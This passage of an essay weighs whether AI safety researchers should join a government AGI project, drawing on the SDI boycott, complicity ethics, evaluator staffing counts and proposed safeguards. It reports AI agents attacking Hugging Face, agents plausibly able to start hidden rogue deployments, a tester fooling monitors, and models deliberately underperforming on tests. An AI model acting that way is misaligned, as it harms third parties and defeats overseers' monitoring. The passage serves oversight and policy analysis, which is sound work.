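A government has wanted scientists' names for this purpose before. In 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars. Many physicists thought the shield would never work. The Pentagon's SDI office set up a branch to fund basic research, including at universities, and in March 1985 the branch's head, James Ionson, briefed 240 academics from 124 institutions. According to *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* in Physics Today,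 he claimed that their participation would add prestige and "influence the Congress to be more generous in funding the program."

MIT's president, Paul Gray, called this a manipulative attempt to get an implicit endorsement from universities, and said that MIT "will not be so used." He didn't forbid the research, but said nobody should take MIT's participation as support for SDI. Ionson later denied part of the charge. Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that when an interviewer asked Ionson whether he had founded the programme partly to build support on campuses, he called this "absolute garbage." So there is good evidence that an official expected academics' names to help with Congress, but that doesn't show the names changed any votes.

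If he was right, a researcher's name would help an AGI project most before Congress first voted to fund it, when supporters could cite her willingness to join as a reason to vote yes. Congress would vote on the budget again each year, but once it had paid for the data centres, it would probably be reluctant to abandon them, no matter who resigned.

A government begins with some trust that companies lack. Voters chose its leaders, and many would support anything presented as national defence, so a few alignment researchers might add little to the project's legitimacy. Secrecy makes their presence matter more, because outsiders who couldn't test the project's models would have to rely more on what they knew about the people working on them.

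### Who would respond

Legislators already pay attention to safety researchers, and they responded quickly to the November warnings from company staff. A senator worried by those warnings might relax if the same people took jobs at a government project in March.

The effect on the public is harder to judge, since neither Ionson's claim nor the physicists' later campaign shows whether voters trusted SDI more because universities took part. There is older evidence that scientists' names can change people's opinions. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), by the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, describes an experiment in which Yale students read articles that were identical except for the supposed source. An article on whether a practical atomic submarine could yet be built moved a net 36% of readers towards its view when it carried Robert Oppenheimer's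 name, and a net 0% when it carried that of the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across all four topics in the study, the trusted sources' advantage had disappeared four weeks later.

The experiment tested writing attributed to a scientist, and taking a job sends a vaguer message. The readers were also students with no particular stake in submarines. Still, the result suggests that a respected name could more easily help a project through a vote than win it lasting trust.

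A researcher's choice could also influence allied governments, which matters especially for a project like Forethought's, which needs several countries to sign a treaty. If researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute joined, British ministers might assume that their own experts had checked the project. The experts' refusal might influence ministers less. The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI* reported that more than 500 British scientists, including 22 Fellows of the Royal Society, had pledged to refuse SDI money. Their government had agreed in December 1985 to take part in the research, and it didn't withdraw.

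Chinese officials who feared an American accident might be reassured that alignment experts had joined the project, or they might conclude that the Americans were serious and getting close, and speed up their own work. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one. Prominent AI researchers who suddenly stopped publishing could alarm Beijing in the same way, whatever they were working on.

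Potential recruits might be the easiest people to influence, because they know who the good researchers are. An engineer who would normally avoid a weapons programme might join one if people she admired were already there, and she might work on making the models more capable. The Strategic Defense Initiative office seems to have understood this. In 1985 it told academics that their colleagues had responded to its programme with overwhelming enthusiasm, and annoyance at that message helped start a boycott.

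### What an audience should conclude

How much trust a researcher's presence should add depends on how often people like her join bad projects. Suppose that 30 of every 100 projects a government might set up would be careful and 70 careless, and that outsiders can't tell which are which. If safety researchers join 80% of the careful projects and 60% of the careless ones, they would join 24 careful projects and 42 careless ones. For a senator who saw safety researchers on a project's staff, the probability that it was careful would be 24/66, or about 36%, up from 30% before he knew about them. Their presence should therefore hardly affect his opinion.

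Now suppose the researchers are choosier and join only 10% of the careless projects. They would join 24 careful projects and 7 careless ones, so the probability that a project they join is careful would rise to 24/31, or about 77%.

The same result is quicker to work out with odds. The odds that a project is careful start at 3 to 7. A senator should multiply them by the rate at which researchers join careful projects divided by the rate at which they join careless ones. Multiplying by 80/60 in the first case gives 4 to 7, and multiplying by 80/10 in the second gives 24 to 7.

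The danger is that he assumes researchers are choosy about which projects they join when they aren't. He would then believe that a project they joined was 77% likely to be careful, when the true figure was 36%. If he voted for every project he thought was probably careful, he would fund all 66 that researchers joined, including 42 careless ones. This could happen without any researcher lying to him, since each might have had a good private reason for joining, such as hoping to fix a bad project from inside.

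The main argument for joining makes this mistake more likely. A careless project needs cautious people more than a careful one does, so researchers who accept the argument might join 60% of careful projects and 80% of careless ones. If 30% of projects are careful, learning that safety researchers had joined one should lower the senator's estimate that it is careful from 30% to about 24% (18/74). People don't conclude that a house is safe because firefighters are standing outside it, and if outsiders thought of safety researchers the same way, a researcher could join without giving false comfort. But a project's director would have good reason to present her as a building inspector who had approved the house.

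Refusal is also more informative when researchers are choosy. If they join 60% of careless projects, a project that none of them has joined has about an 18% chance of being careful (6/34). If they join only 10% of careless projects, the chance is about 9% (6/69). This partly supports Ellen's point about communities. What an outsider can infer from joining depends on what the whole field usually does, so one researcher's choice barely changes it.

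The example treats joining as all or nothing, but real audiences would see some researchers accept and others refuse. They might also know something about the project itself. For instance, a senator who had read a law guaranteeing outside tests wouldn't need to rely on the staff list to guess how safe the project was.

### Complicity and the lesser evil

So far, legitimation has mattered only because of what other people might do in response. Some philosophers would also ask whether the researcher shares the blame if the project does wrong. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution, actual or potential, to a wrong that someone else commits. In its account, people who commit the wrong together are worse than complicit, and each bears full responsibility for it. Someone whose involvement has no causal effect at all isn't complicit,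 even if the association looks bad.

If the project were careful, there might be no wrong for the researcher to be complicit in. If it were reckless and her name helped it win funding, she would be complicit even if she spent all her time there trying to make it safer. If nobody outside knew or cared that she worked there, she wouldn't be complicit in this way, though her technical work might still contribute to the wrong.

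The summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula for blame:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*).

A researcher's blame for joining can be estimated as (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*), where each factor ranges from 0 to 1. *R* is how responsible she is, which depends on whether she acted freely and knew what she was contributing to. *B* is how bad the main wrong is, *C* is how much she contributed to it, and *S* is how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. Suppose a researcher freely joins a project that she knows is reckless, so *R* is 1 and *B* is 0.8. If *C* is 0.1 and she doesn't share the aim of winning at any risk, so *S* is 0, her blame is 0.08. A colleague who contributes the same amount but half shares that aim has a blame of 0.58. If officials had hidden the recklessness from the first researcher, *R* might fall to 0.5 and her blame to 0.04.

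The formula's parts make a useful checklist, though the numbers can't measure anyone's guilt. *C* is larger if the contribution is essential, close to the harm or hard to reverse. A researcher's reputation would rarely be essential to funding a project, and it would be far from any eventual disaster. But it might be hard to reverse, because if she resigned after a year, Congress would already have spent the money.

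Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity can be the right choice. Aid workers may have to let a warlord take some of their supplies so that people don't starve. But they think the workers should admit that this helps the warlord and that good intentions don't make it harmless. Similarly, a researcher could decide that joining was right and still count legitimation as a harm she had done.

Hannah Arendt was much harsher about choosing a lesser evil. After the Second World War, many German officials said they had stayed in their jobs to prevent worse things, and that people who withdrew from public life had cared only about their own souls. Arendt replied in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964) that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil." The Nazi persecution of the Jews had advanced through a series of measures, and at each one people had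 argued that refusing to cooperate would make matters worse.

Arendt also rejected the defence that anyone else would have done the same job. Ellen's critic used the same replaceability argument in a far less serious case. Arendt allowed that every cog in a bureaucracy may be replaceable, but said a court would still ask the defendant why he had become one. She thought that adults who obey in politics are also supporting the organisation they work for, and that no leader could do anything if enough people withheld that support.

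The gradual sequence Arendt described could happen anywhere, though she said that most of her argument applied to totalitarian governments. It would be absurd to treat an American laboratory as one, since a researcher there could resign, vote against the president and tell a congressional committee what was wrong. But a tester might accept a shorter evaluation this month because the alternative was none, then accept the model's use in a military planning office because at least she had tested it. Each choice could be reasonable by itself, and after a year she might be defending a project she would never have agreed to join.

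Arendt thought staying in office could have made political sense if the officials had tried to overthrow Hitler early on, but most of those who later used the argument hadn't tried. The equivalent question for a safety researcher is what she would do with her position. The people Arendt admired refused to take part because they couldn't have lived with themselves otherwise, and they didn't expect refusing to change the world. A researcher who feels this way about building AGI has a reason to refuse however safe she thinks the project is.

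### Refusing together

If a researcher turns down a job privately, outsiders may never learn that she was asked. The physicists who opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) therefore refused in public. In 1985, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, a postdoctoral researcher and a graduate student at Cornell, helped start a pledge never to seek or accept SDI money. In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society, signers warned that participation would "give legitimacy to this program" while officials were seeking prestigious institutions' involvement to win over Congress.

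Within a year, about 3,700 university teachers and 2,800 graduate students had signed the boycott pledge, including 57% of the faculty at the 20 top-ranked physics departments. *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, in the Los Angeles Times, also reported Ionson's reply that most of them worked in fields SDI didn't need. His office had received 3,000 research proposals in early 1986 and had money for only a tenth of them. The boycott failed to stop recruitment. By 1988, according to Physics Today, his programme was paying for about 550 contracts that employed some 2,200 people, and around half of the contracts were at universities.

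The physicists' boycott may have had more effect in Congress, which cut Reagan's SDI request for 1988 from $5.8 billion to $3.9 billion. Time's *Star Wars Hollow Promise* attributed much of the disbelief in Congress to technical doubts. Scribner, in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, pointed to studies by respected experts, and the American Physical Society had published a large one on laser and particle-beam weapons in 1987. Its panel had access to classified information and concluded that physicists needed a decade or more of research to find out whether such weapons could work. Congress was also worried about the budget deficit, so nobody can say how much of the cut the boycott caused. The physicists who studied the technology may have been more persuasive than those who refused to work on it.

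A boycott of an AGI project could have more effect because the field is much smaller. If most experienced alignment researchers refused to join, the project couldn't replace them from 3,000 proposals. But it might go ahead with inexperienced researchers, in which case a boycott meant to make the project look less safe would have made it less safe. Whether the boycott was worthwhile would depend on whether Congress then stopped the project.

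Some also object to the pressure that a boycott puts on people. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the signers' concern about SDI but urged extreme caution about pressing colleagues to refuse the money. The Nobel laureate Arno Penzias wouldn't sign a separate statement against SDI because he thought it dishonest to use his credentials to judge a programme he hadn't studied. His objection would also apply to a safety researcher who denounced an AGI project before anyone had written its rules, though waiting for the rules might mean missing the founding vote.

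### Joining as a known critic

A well-known critic could make outsiders more worried by joining. If she had said for years that AGI might kill everyone, they could take her hiring as a sign that the government thought the danger was real. Her warnings would also be more credible than an outsider's, because she would know more and would be risking her job.

But people outside the project have to hear her objections. Roy Woodruff ran nuclear weapons design at the Livermore laboratory in California and thought that Edward Teller had oversold an X-ray laser weapon, proposed for SDI, to senior officials. Woodruff asked for reassignment in October 1985, but preferred to keep his allegations within the University of California, which managed the laboratory. Two years later, he agreed to meet congressional leaders, but only after the press had reported his charges, according to the Los Angeles Times'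 *'Star Wars' Critic Called to Washington*. Until then, most people in Congress could have counted him as another distinguished scientist working on the programme.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, tried to prevent this kind of misunderstanding when he took a job at Anthropic in 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he worried that safety researchers who join AI companies signal "an inaccurate degree of endorsement," so he published his disagreements. He wrote that the technology had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic had no adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also admitted that his choice signaled something, since he would have felt less comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic agreed to let him keep writing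 about AI without its approval, except about his work there.

The Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today that no disclaimer of this kind could "neutralize the implicit scientific endorsement" that every application for SDI funding would convey to Congress. He was probably right that a legislator would remember the number of applicants better than their caveats. But many scientists speaking together could correct that impression. In *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), current and former staff of government and industry laboratories objected that the administration had given a false impression of almost unanimous support. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, also paid for a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists, who opposed it by nearly two to one, Physics Today (1986) reported. Congress can learn what experts think much more directly from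 a poll like this than from a list of who has taken a job.

The earlier example can also account for candour. Researchers joined 24 careful projects and 42 careless ones. Suppose they publicly criticise 20% of the careful projects and 70% of the careless ones. If they criticise a project, the chance that it is careful falls from 36% to about 14%. If they don't, it rises to about 60%, because they would have criticised most careless projects.

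On a classified project, researchers' silence might mean only that they weren't allowed to speak. A senator who knew this would go back to 36%, but one who didn't might mistake the silence for approval. A researcher could publish her doubts before signing a secrecy agreement, as Carlsmith did before starting work, but what she published would soon be out of date.

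## Counting what independent institutions lose

A researcher who joins the project usually has to leave another job, though she may not have to if she works at a frontier company that has become a contractor. If she leaves an independent evaluator, the public loses someone who could examine an AI developer and publish what she found. To weigh that loss, she needs to know what evaluators have accomplished and how soon someone could replace her.

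### What evaluators found out in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked outsiders to investigate. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, did the work. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt say they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, trying to form their own understanding of what the agents had done. Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune (2026). The outsiders showed that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, rather than one or two, as previously thought, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

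OpenAI limited the inquiry to events up to 13 July, so the investigators couldn't judge how the company handled the aftermath. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. That would take more people than evaluators have now.

Company staff could have done much of this work, and OpenAI's staff did write their own report. But people who investigate their employer may see what they expect to see, and OpenAI says it uses outsiders partly to protect against this "self-confirmation". Staff also can't usually publish without permission.

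Evaluators can also disagree with a company in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger from AI that automates research, and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. An Anthropic employee could have made the same criticism in a meeting, but the report's readers would probably never have heard it.

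Later that month, METR published a risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had access to their most capable internal models and to some private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. But they couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it.

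To test the monitoring, one METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a model trying to avoid detection. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR concluded that evading the monitors would be very hard for them.

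Nobody at a single company could have written METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, because companies don't show their unreleased models to rivals. The four companies had no right to approve the report, though it warns that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. If METR's staff left, the British and American governments' institutes could still test some unreleased models, but the public would depend much more on what each company chose to write about itself.

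### What became of the embedded evaluators

When Amodei and Altman promised in September to take in embedded evaluators, OpenAI had just tried a small version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, and they found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that both were accompanied on site and used devices that never left the premises. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

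Anthropic was the first to keep its promise. *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what was removed.

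METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what the missing evidence shows. METR's reputation therefore matters a great deal, and an evaluator's conclusions might carry less weight if it lost its best-known people.

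Six people may also be too few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and said METR's staff would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Krell still preferred the arrangement to having none.

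OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and will do a second assessment if the two agree on its scope. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers understand what happens inside models during training. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

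None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main purpose of embedded evaluators (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). They also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed the month before, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

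The companies choose their evaluators and can still withhold a lot from them, and OpenAI's agreements last only months. But a year earlier, no outsiders had this much access. Evaluators now have more to examine than their staff can handle, so a state project would be recruiting from them at a bad time.

### How many people there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the most careful public count of the field, lists 67 active organisations doing technical safety research and estimates the staff of each from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. It estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical safety in 2025, up from 300 in a 2022 estimate. Another 500 did non-technical work such as policy.

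The real number is probably higher. Readers noticed that the author's figures for past years had risen with each revision, and one reader calculated that, if the pattern continued, the 2025 count would rise by 50 to 100%, to between 900 and 1,200 technical staff. The author also counted only 30 people at Google DeepMind, where another reader thought there were more than 40, and mostly left out company staff who work on safety some of the time.

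The count is also more than a year old. If technical staff kept growing by about 21% a year, the 600 counted would become about 730 by late 2026, before adding the people the author missed. Anthropic's decision in November to move over 100 staff to safety work would by itself be a large addition.

The organisations are sorted by research topic instead of type of employer, so dividing the field between companies, non-profits, universities and governments takes guesswork. Suppose 1,000 people do technical safety work in December 2026, with 500 at companies, 200 at non-profits and similar independent groups, 150 at universities and 150 at government institutes.

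Individual evaluators are small. METR's website named 25 technical and 7 operations staff in late November, and METR also has leaders and policy staff. Redwood may have roughly 15 staff and Apollo roughly 30. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is much bigger, with over 100 technical staff.

### Where a hundred recruits would come from

If the project hired 100 technical safety researchers in proportion to where they work now, every institution would lose a tenth of its safety staff. But it might not hire in proportion. If the project ran through contracts with the main companies, their safety staff would already be working on it, and all 100 recruits might come from outside those companies. Or the project might want people who have trained the largest models, in which case it might take 80 of the 100 from companies. In the table, the project recruits evenly within whatever group it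 draws on. The totals for non-profits and government institutes include the named evaluators.

| Institution | Technical staff | Lost if the project hires in proportion | Lost if it hires only outside companies | Lost if 80 come from companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 500 | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Non-profits | 200 | 20 | 40 | 8 |
| Universities | 150 | 15 | 30 | 6 |
| Government institutes | 150 | 15 | 30 | 6 |
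| METR | 25 | 2 or 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Redwood Research | 15 | 1 or 2 | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| Apollo Research | 30 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 100 | 10 | 20 | 4 |

Whether an institution could manage with fewer people depends on what it is trying to do. METR has six staff inside Anthropic. To examine all four companies from its risk report as closely, it would need 24, nearly all its technical staff. It couldn't do that if it lost two or three people. If it lost five, it could still cover three companies but would have only two people left to maintain its benchmarks and investigate new incidents.

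The British institute could lose 20 people and still have more technical staff than the other three evaluators combined. Apollo would lose as many people as it is sending to OpenAI. Redwood would have 12 people left, enough to continue its research, but it might stop lending staff to investigations like the ones it joined over the summer.

Security clearances could make things worse for the American evaluators. If a purely American project hired only from outside the companies and couldn't clear anyone from the British institute or London-based Apollo, it would take its 100 recruits from the other 370 people, or 27% of that group. At that rate, METR would lose about seven people and have 18 left, exactly enough for three companies. Redwood would lose four.

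These are averages, and a small institution could lose a much larger share of its staff by chance. Suppose each outside researcher independently had a 20% chance of leaving for the project. Redwood would have about a 16% chance of losing at least a third of its staff, while the British institute's chance would be less than 0.1%. In practice, people often follow a colleague they admire, which makes large losses at a small organisation more likely than in this example. A well-known researcher at Redwood should therefore consider whether colleagues would follow her.

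So the project could hire 100 people without forcing any of these evaluators to close, unless it recruited heavily from one or two of them. Most of the damage would be assessments that nobody had time to do.

### How quickly someone could replace her

The field is growing fast enough to replace 100 people in numbers. If it has 1,000 people and grows by 21% a year, it gains 210 in a year, or 100 in about six months. METR also has the money to hire newcomers. In August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. One of its job advertisements offers between $286,000 and $503,000 a year. At $400,000 each, $71 million would pay all 32 technical and operations staff listed on its website for about five and a half years, ignoring its other costs. METR has also reported strong interest from candidates,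 including people from top PhD programmes.

Experience takes longer to replace. The same METR advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, mentions informal work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2022. METR got employee-like access to Anthropic four years later. Reuters reported that AI companies worry about embedded evaluators taking their secrets to rivals, so they may be slow to admit a stranger in place of someone they know. The most qualified replacements may also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, so a senior researcher who left a frontier company might have to sell her shares before evaluating that company.

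Suppose an experienced evaluator leaves an independent institution, which takes six months to fill her post. Her replacement does 40% as much useful work as she did in the first year, 70% in the second, and the same amount after that. The institution loses 0.5 person-years while the post is empty, then 0.6 and 0.3 in the next two years, or 1.4 in total. About two thirds of this loss would come in the first 15 months. If she left in December 2026, those months would fall before OpenAI's target date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Evaluators may be most useful while her replacement would still be learning the job.

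Hiring an experienced replacement from another evaluator would avoid much of that delay, but it would leave a vacancy there. Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist when he investigated the Hugging Face attack in August, and by late November METR listed him among its technical staff, so Redwood lost him while METR avoided having to train a beginner. If every organisation replaces its senior staff this way, a newcomer eventually fills the last vacancy, and the field outside the project still has one fewer experienced person.

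Universities have a related problem, because many newcomers learn from people who already work in the field. If a professor who supervises four doctoral students joins a classified project, she probably can't take them with her. Some would find other supervisors, but others might leave the field. A project that hired 30 academics could therefore slow the training of the researchers who were supposed to replace them.

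The project, too, would hire someone else if she refused the job, so she should count only the difference between her work and that person's. Suppose the next applicant would do 80% as well as she would. Over the two and a half years that the evaluator takes to recover, joining adds 0.2 × 2.5, or 0.5 person-years, to the project's safety work. The evaluator loses 1.4 person-years. On this measure, joining is worth it only if a year of safety work inside the project does at least 2.8 times as much good as a year outside. If the next applicant would do only half as well, she adds 1.25 person-years, and the required ratio falls to about 1.1.

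The rarer her skills, the more the project gains by hiring her and the more METR loses. Someone who has investigated a real incident would be hard for the project to match and for METR to replace. A researcher two years out of a PhD might make little difference to either, and could reasonably give more weight to the other considerations.

### When outsiders have little to examine

The ratio of 2.8 might be easy to reach if a government built AGI in one project. METR got its access because companies agreed to it, and a classified project could refuse. A year of work inside the project could easily be worth ten times as much as a year testing the models still on sale, and evaluators who stayed out to protect their independence would have little use for that independence.

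The project might not take many people from independent institutions. Company staff know how to train the largest models, and their companies already have contracts with the agency likely to run the project. If 80 of the 100 recruits came from companies, METR would lose about one person. Most safety researchers who joined would then be leaving a company, so concern about emptying the independent institutions would be a poor reason for them to refuse.

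Outside work could still influence a closed project. METR has released Hawk, its system for running large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it. Staff on a secret project could use such tools, and read published research on how models deceive their testers, without telling anyone. Evaluators would also be useful before the project began, while Congress was deciding whether to fund it and had only the companies' models to judge by. If Congress later cancelled the project, companies would presumably go back to building frontier models, and people would want someone to test them. Researchers who had joined the project might not be able to return to their old work at once, because restrictions could still apply after they left government.

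The founding law could also require the project to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has done voluntarily. METR would then need experienced people with clearances to send in, and the project might already have hired them. A METR researcher who got an offer should ask whether the project would admit a METR team with the right to publish its conclusions, or at least report them to Congress. If so, she could examine the project's models without working for the people who built them, and she might do more good on that team than on the project's staff.

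## Setting conditions before joining and for leaving

A researcher could set several conditions before joining the project, including access for outside evaluators. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse suggests many more in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but explains how it could make one less dangerous. A researcher who asked for the same safeguards would also need to know how each one could fail and what the first signs of failure might be.

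### What to ask for

The most important condition is that someone other than the project's director can stop a model from going ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts, whose approval the project would need before training a model at a new scale of computing power or starting to use one internally. The technical teams would have to give the board a safety case before the main training run, before the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, before anyone in the project used the model, and before the model got access to more systems. Work on that model would stop unless a supermajority of the board accepted the case.

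The details of the law creating an AGI board would matter. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the plants that handle nuclear weapons, can demand access and a reply to its recommendations, but the Department of Energy may reject the recommendations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a better model because it has binding powers over civilian reactors. But in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said there was no cause. A president could also dismiss members of an AGI board, leave their seats empty, or, since there is little agreement on who counts as an expert, fill them with people who don't believe in the dangers. A researcher should worry if seats stay vacant, or if the board starts approving training runs on condition that missing tests are done later.

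She should also ask for the right to halt a training run. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops it, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants something similar for technical staff. One designated person would carry out the request, and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff who asked for the halt would have to justify it within about an hour, and the board would decide on any long pause. Ten mistaken halts of an hour each would add less than 0.5% to the length of a 90-day run.

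Officials might fear that a saboteur would use the right to halt work as a way to slow the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a weaker version, in which staff request a pause and another team quickly reviews the request, but she doubts that this would be fast enough in an emergency. A more likely problem is that staff will have the right but be afraid to use it. If a year passes without a halt, even in a drill, staff have probably learned not to ask for one.

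The board and staff can act on a danger only if someone reports it. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a report about every quarter, and also whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities or effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew by a set factor. When she wrote, OpenAI's policy used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. Over a 64-fold increase in effective compute, reporting at every doubling would produce six of these reports, and reporting at every sixfold increase would produce two. For emergencies, she suggests copying the system that American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the White House to urgent threats. In its first year, that system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

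Reports are only as reliable as the tests behind them, and a model may deliberately do badly on a test. The definitions of capabilities could also be so vague that managers can argue about whether a model has met them. It would be a bad sign if someone rewrote a definition just before a model reached it, or if a model always scored slightly below the threshold while the people using it every day found it much more capable.

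### Limits on automation, and people who can disagree

Once AI systems do much of the research, the staff may not be able to check it all. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the project, and limits on what authority anyone may hand over to AI. To use invented numbers, if careful review takes 500 hours a week at the ordinary pace of research, 50 reviewers working 40 hours each could keep up with a fourfold speed-up. A thirtyfold speed-up would require 375 reviewers, over a third of the safety field if it has 1,000 people.

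A limit like this would be hard to enforce, because people disagree about how to measure the speed-up. The project might also meet its review targets by having AI systems review each other. A researcher could track the hours of human attention that each experiment gets. If the number keeps falling while the official speed-up stays the same, either the researcher or the project is measuring the wrong thing.

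The project also needs people whose only job is to estimate the danger. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a risk monitoring team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and other people to decide how to respond. A separate audit team would look for ways the project's safety methods only appeared to work.

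She admits that there is no established way to forecast an AI catastrophe, so managers could easily dismiss an estimate they disliked or press for a lower one. If the board set the acceptable risk at 1% and the reported estimates were repeatedly 0.8% or 0.9%, the researcher should ask to see the drafts to check whether earlier estimates were higher.

When staff disagree with a decision, the project should have to settle the disagreement. Some government dissent channels only pass objections on. In July 2021, 23 American diplomats used the State Department's channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse, but the withdrawal continued. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a panel of three, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, reviews the case and reaches a decision, which the complainant can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let a stand-in argue the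 case to keep the complainant anonymous.

In a classified compartment of five people, everyone would guess who had complained, so anonymity might not last long. Fear of retaliation has discouraged people from using existing channels, and in 2025 it was still unclear whether whistleblower law covered them, so the founding law should say that it does. It would be a bad sign if nobody used the channel or if the panel always agreed with management, and a worse one if people who used the channel kept moving to less interesting work.

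The seventh safeguard is a unit that develops ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI. It would mostly help the project stop safely if its leaders came to think they should. Hastings-Woodhouse would put the unit in a national laboratory, outside the main project and with less strict clearance requirements, so a researcher who refused to help build AGI might still work there. Foreign scientists might join too, as Soviet scientists did in a joint 1988 experiment on detecting nuclear tests.

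This unit would probably fail by starting too late. A convincing prototype of one proposal for chips that enforce agreed rules would take about 18 months of concerted work. If work started in January 2027, the prototype would be ready in mid-2028, after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The researcher should check that the unit has a budget and a prototype date when the project starts.

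Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a separate intelligence office, so that the people building AGI can't exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. The office would plan for crises such as the theft of a model, a threat of war or a coup by people inside the project. If it always estimated that China was the same few months behind, however fast the Americans were moving, a sceptic might doubt its estimates.

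### What these conditions would not fix

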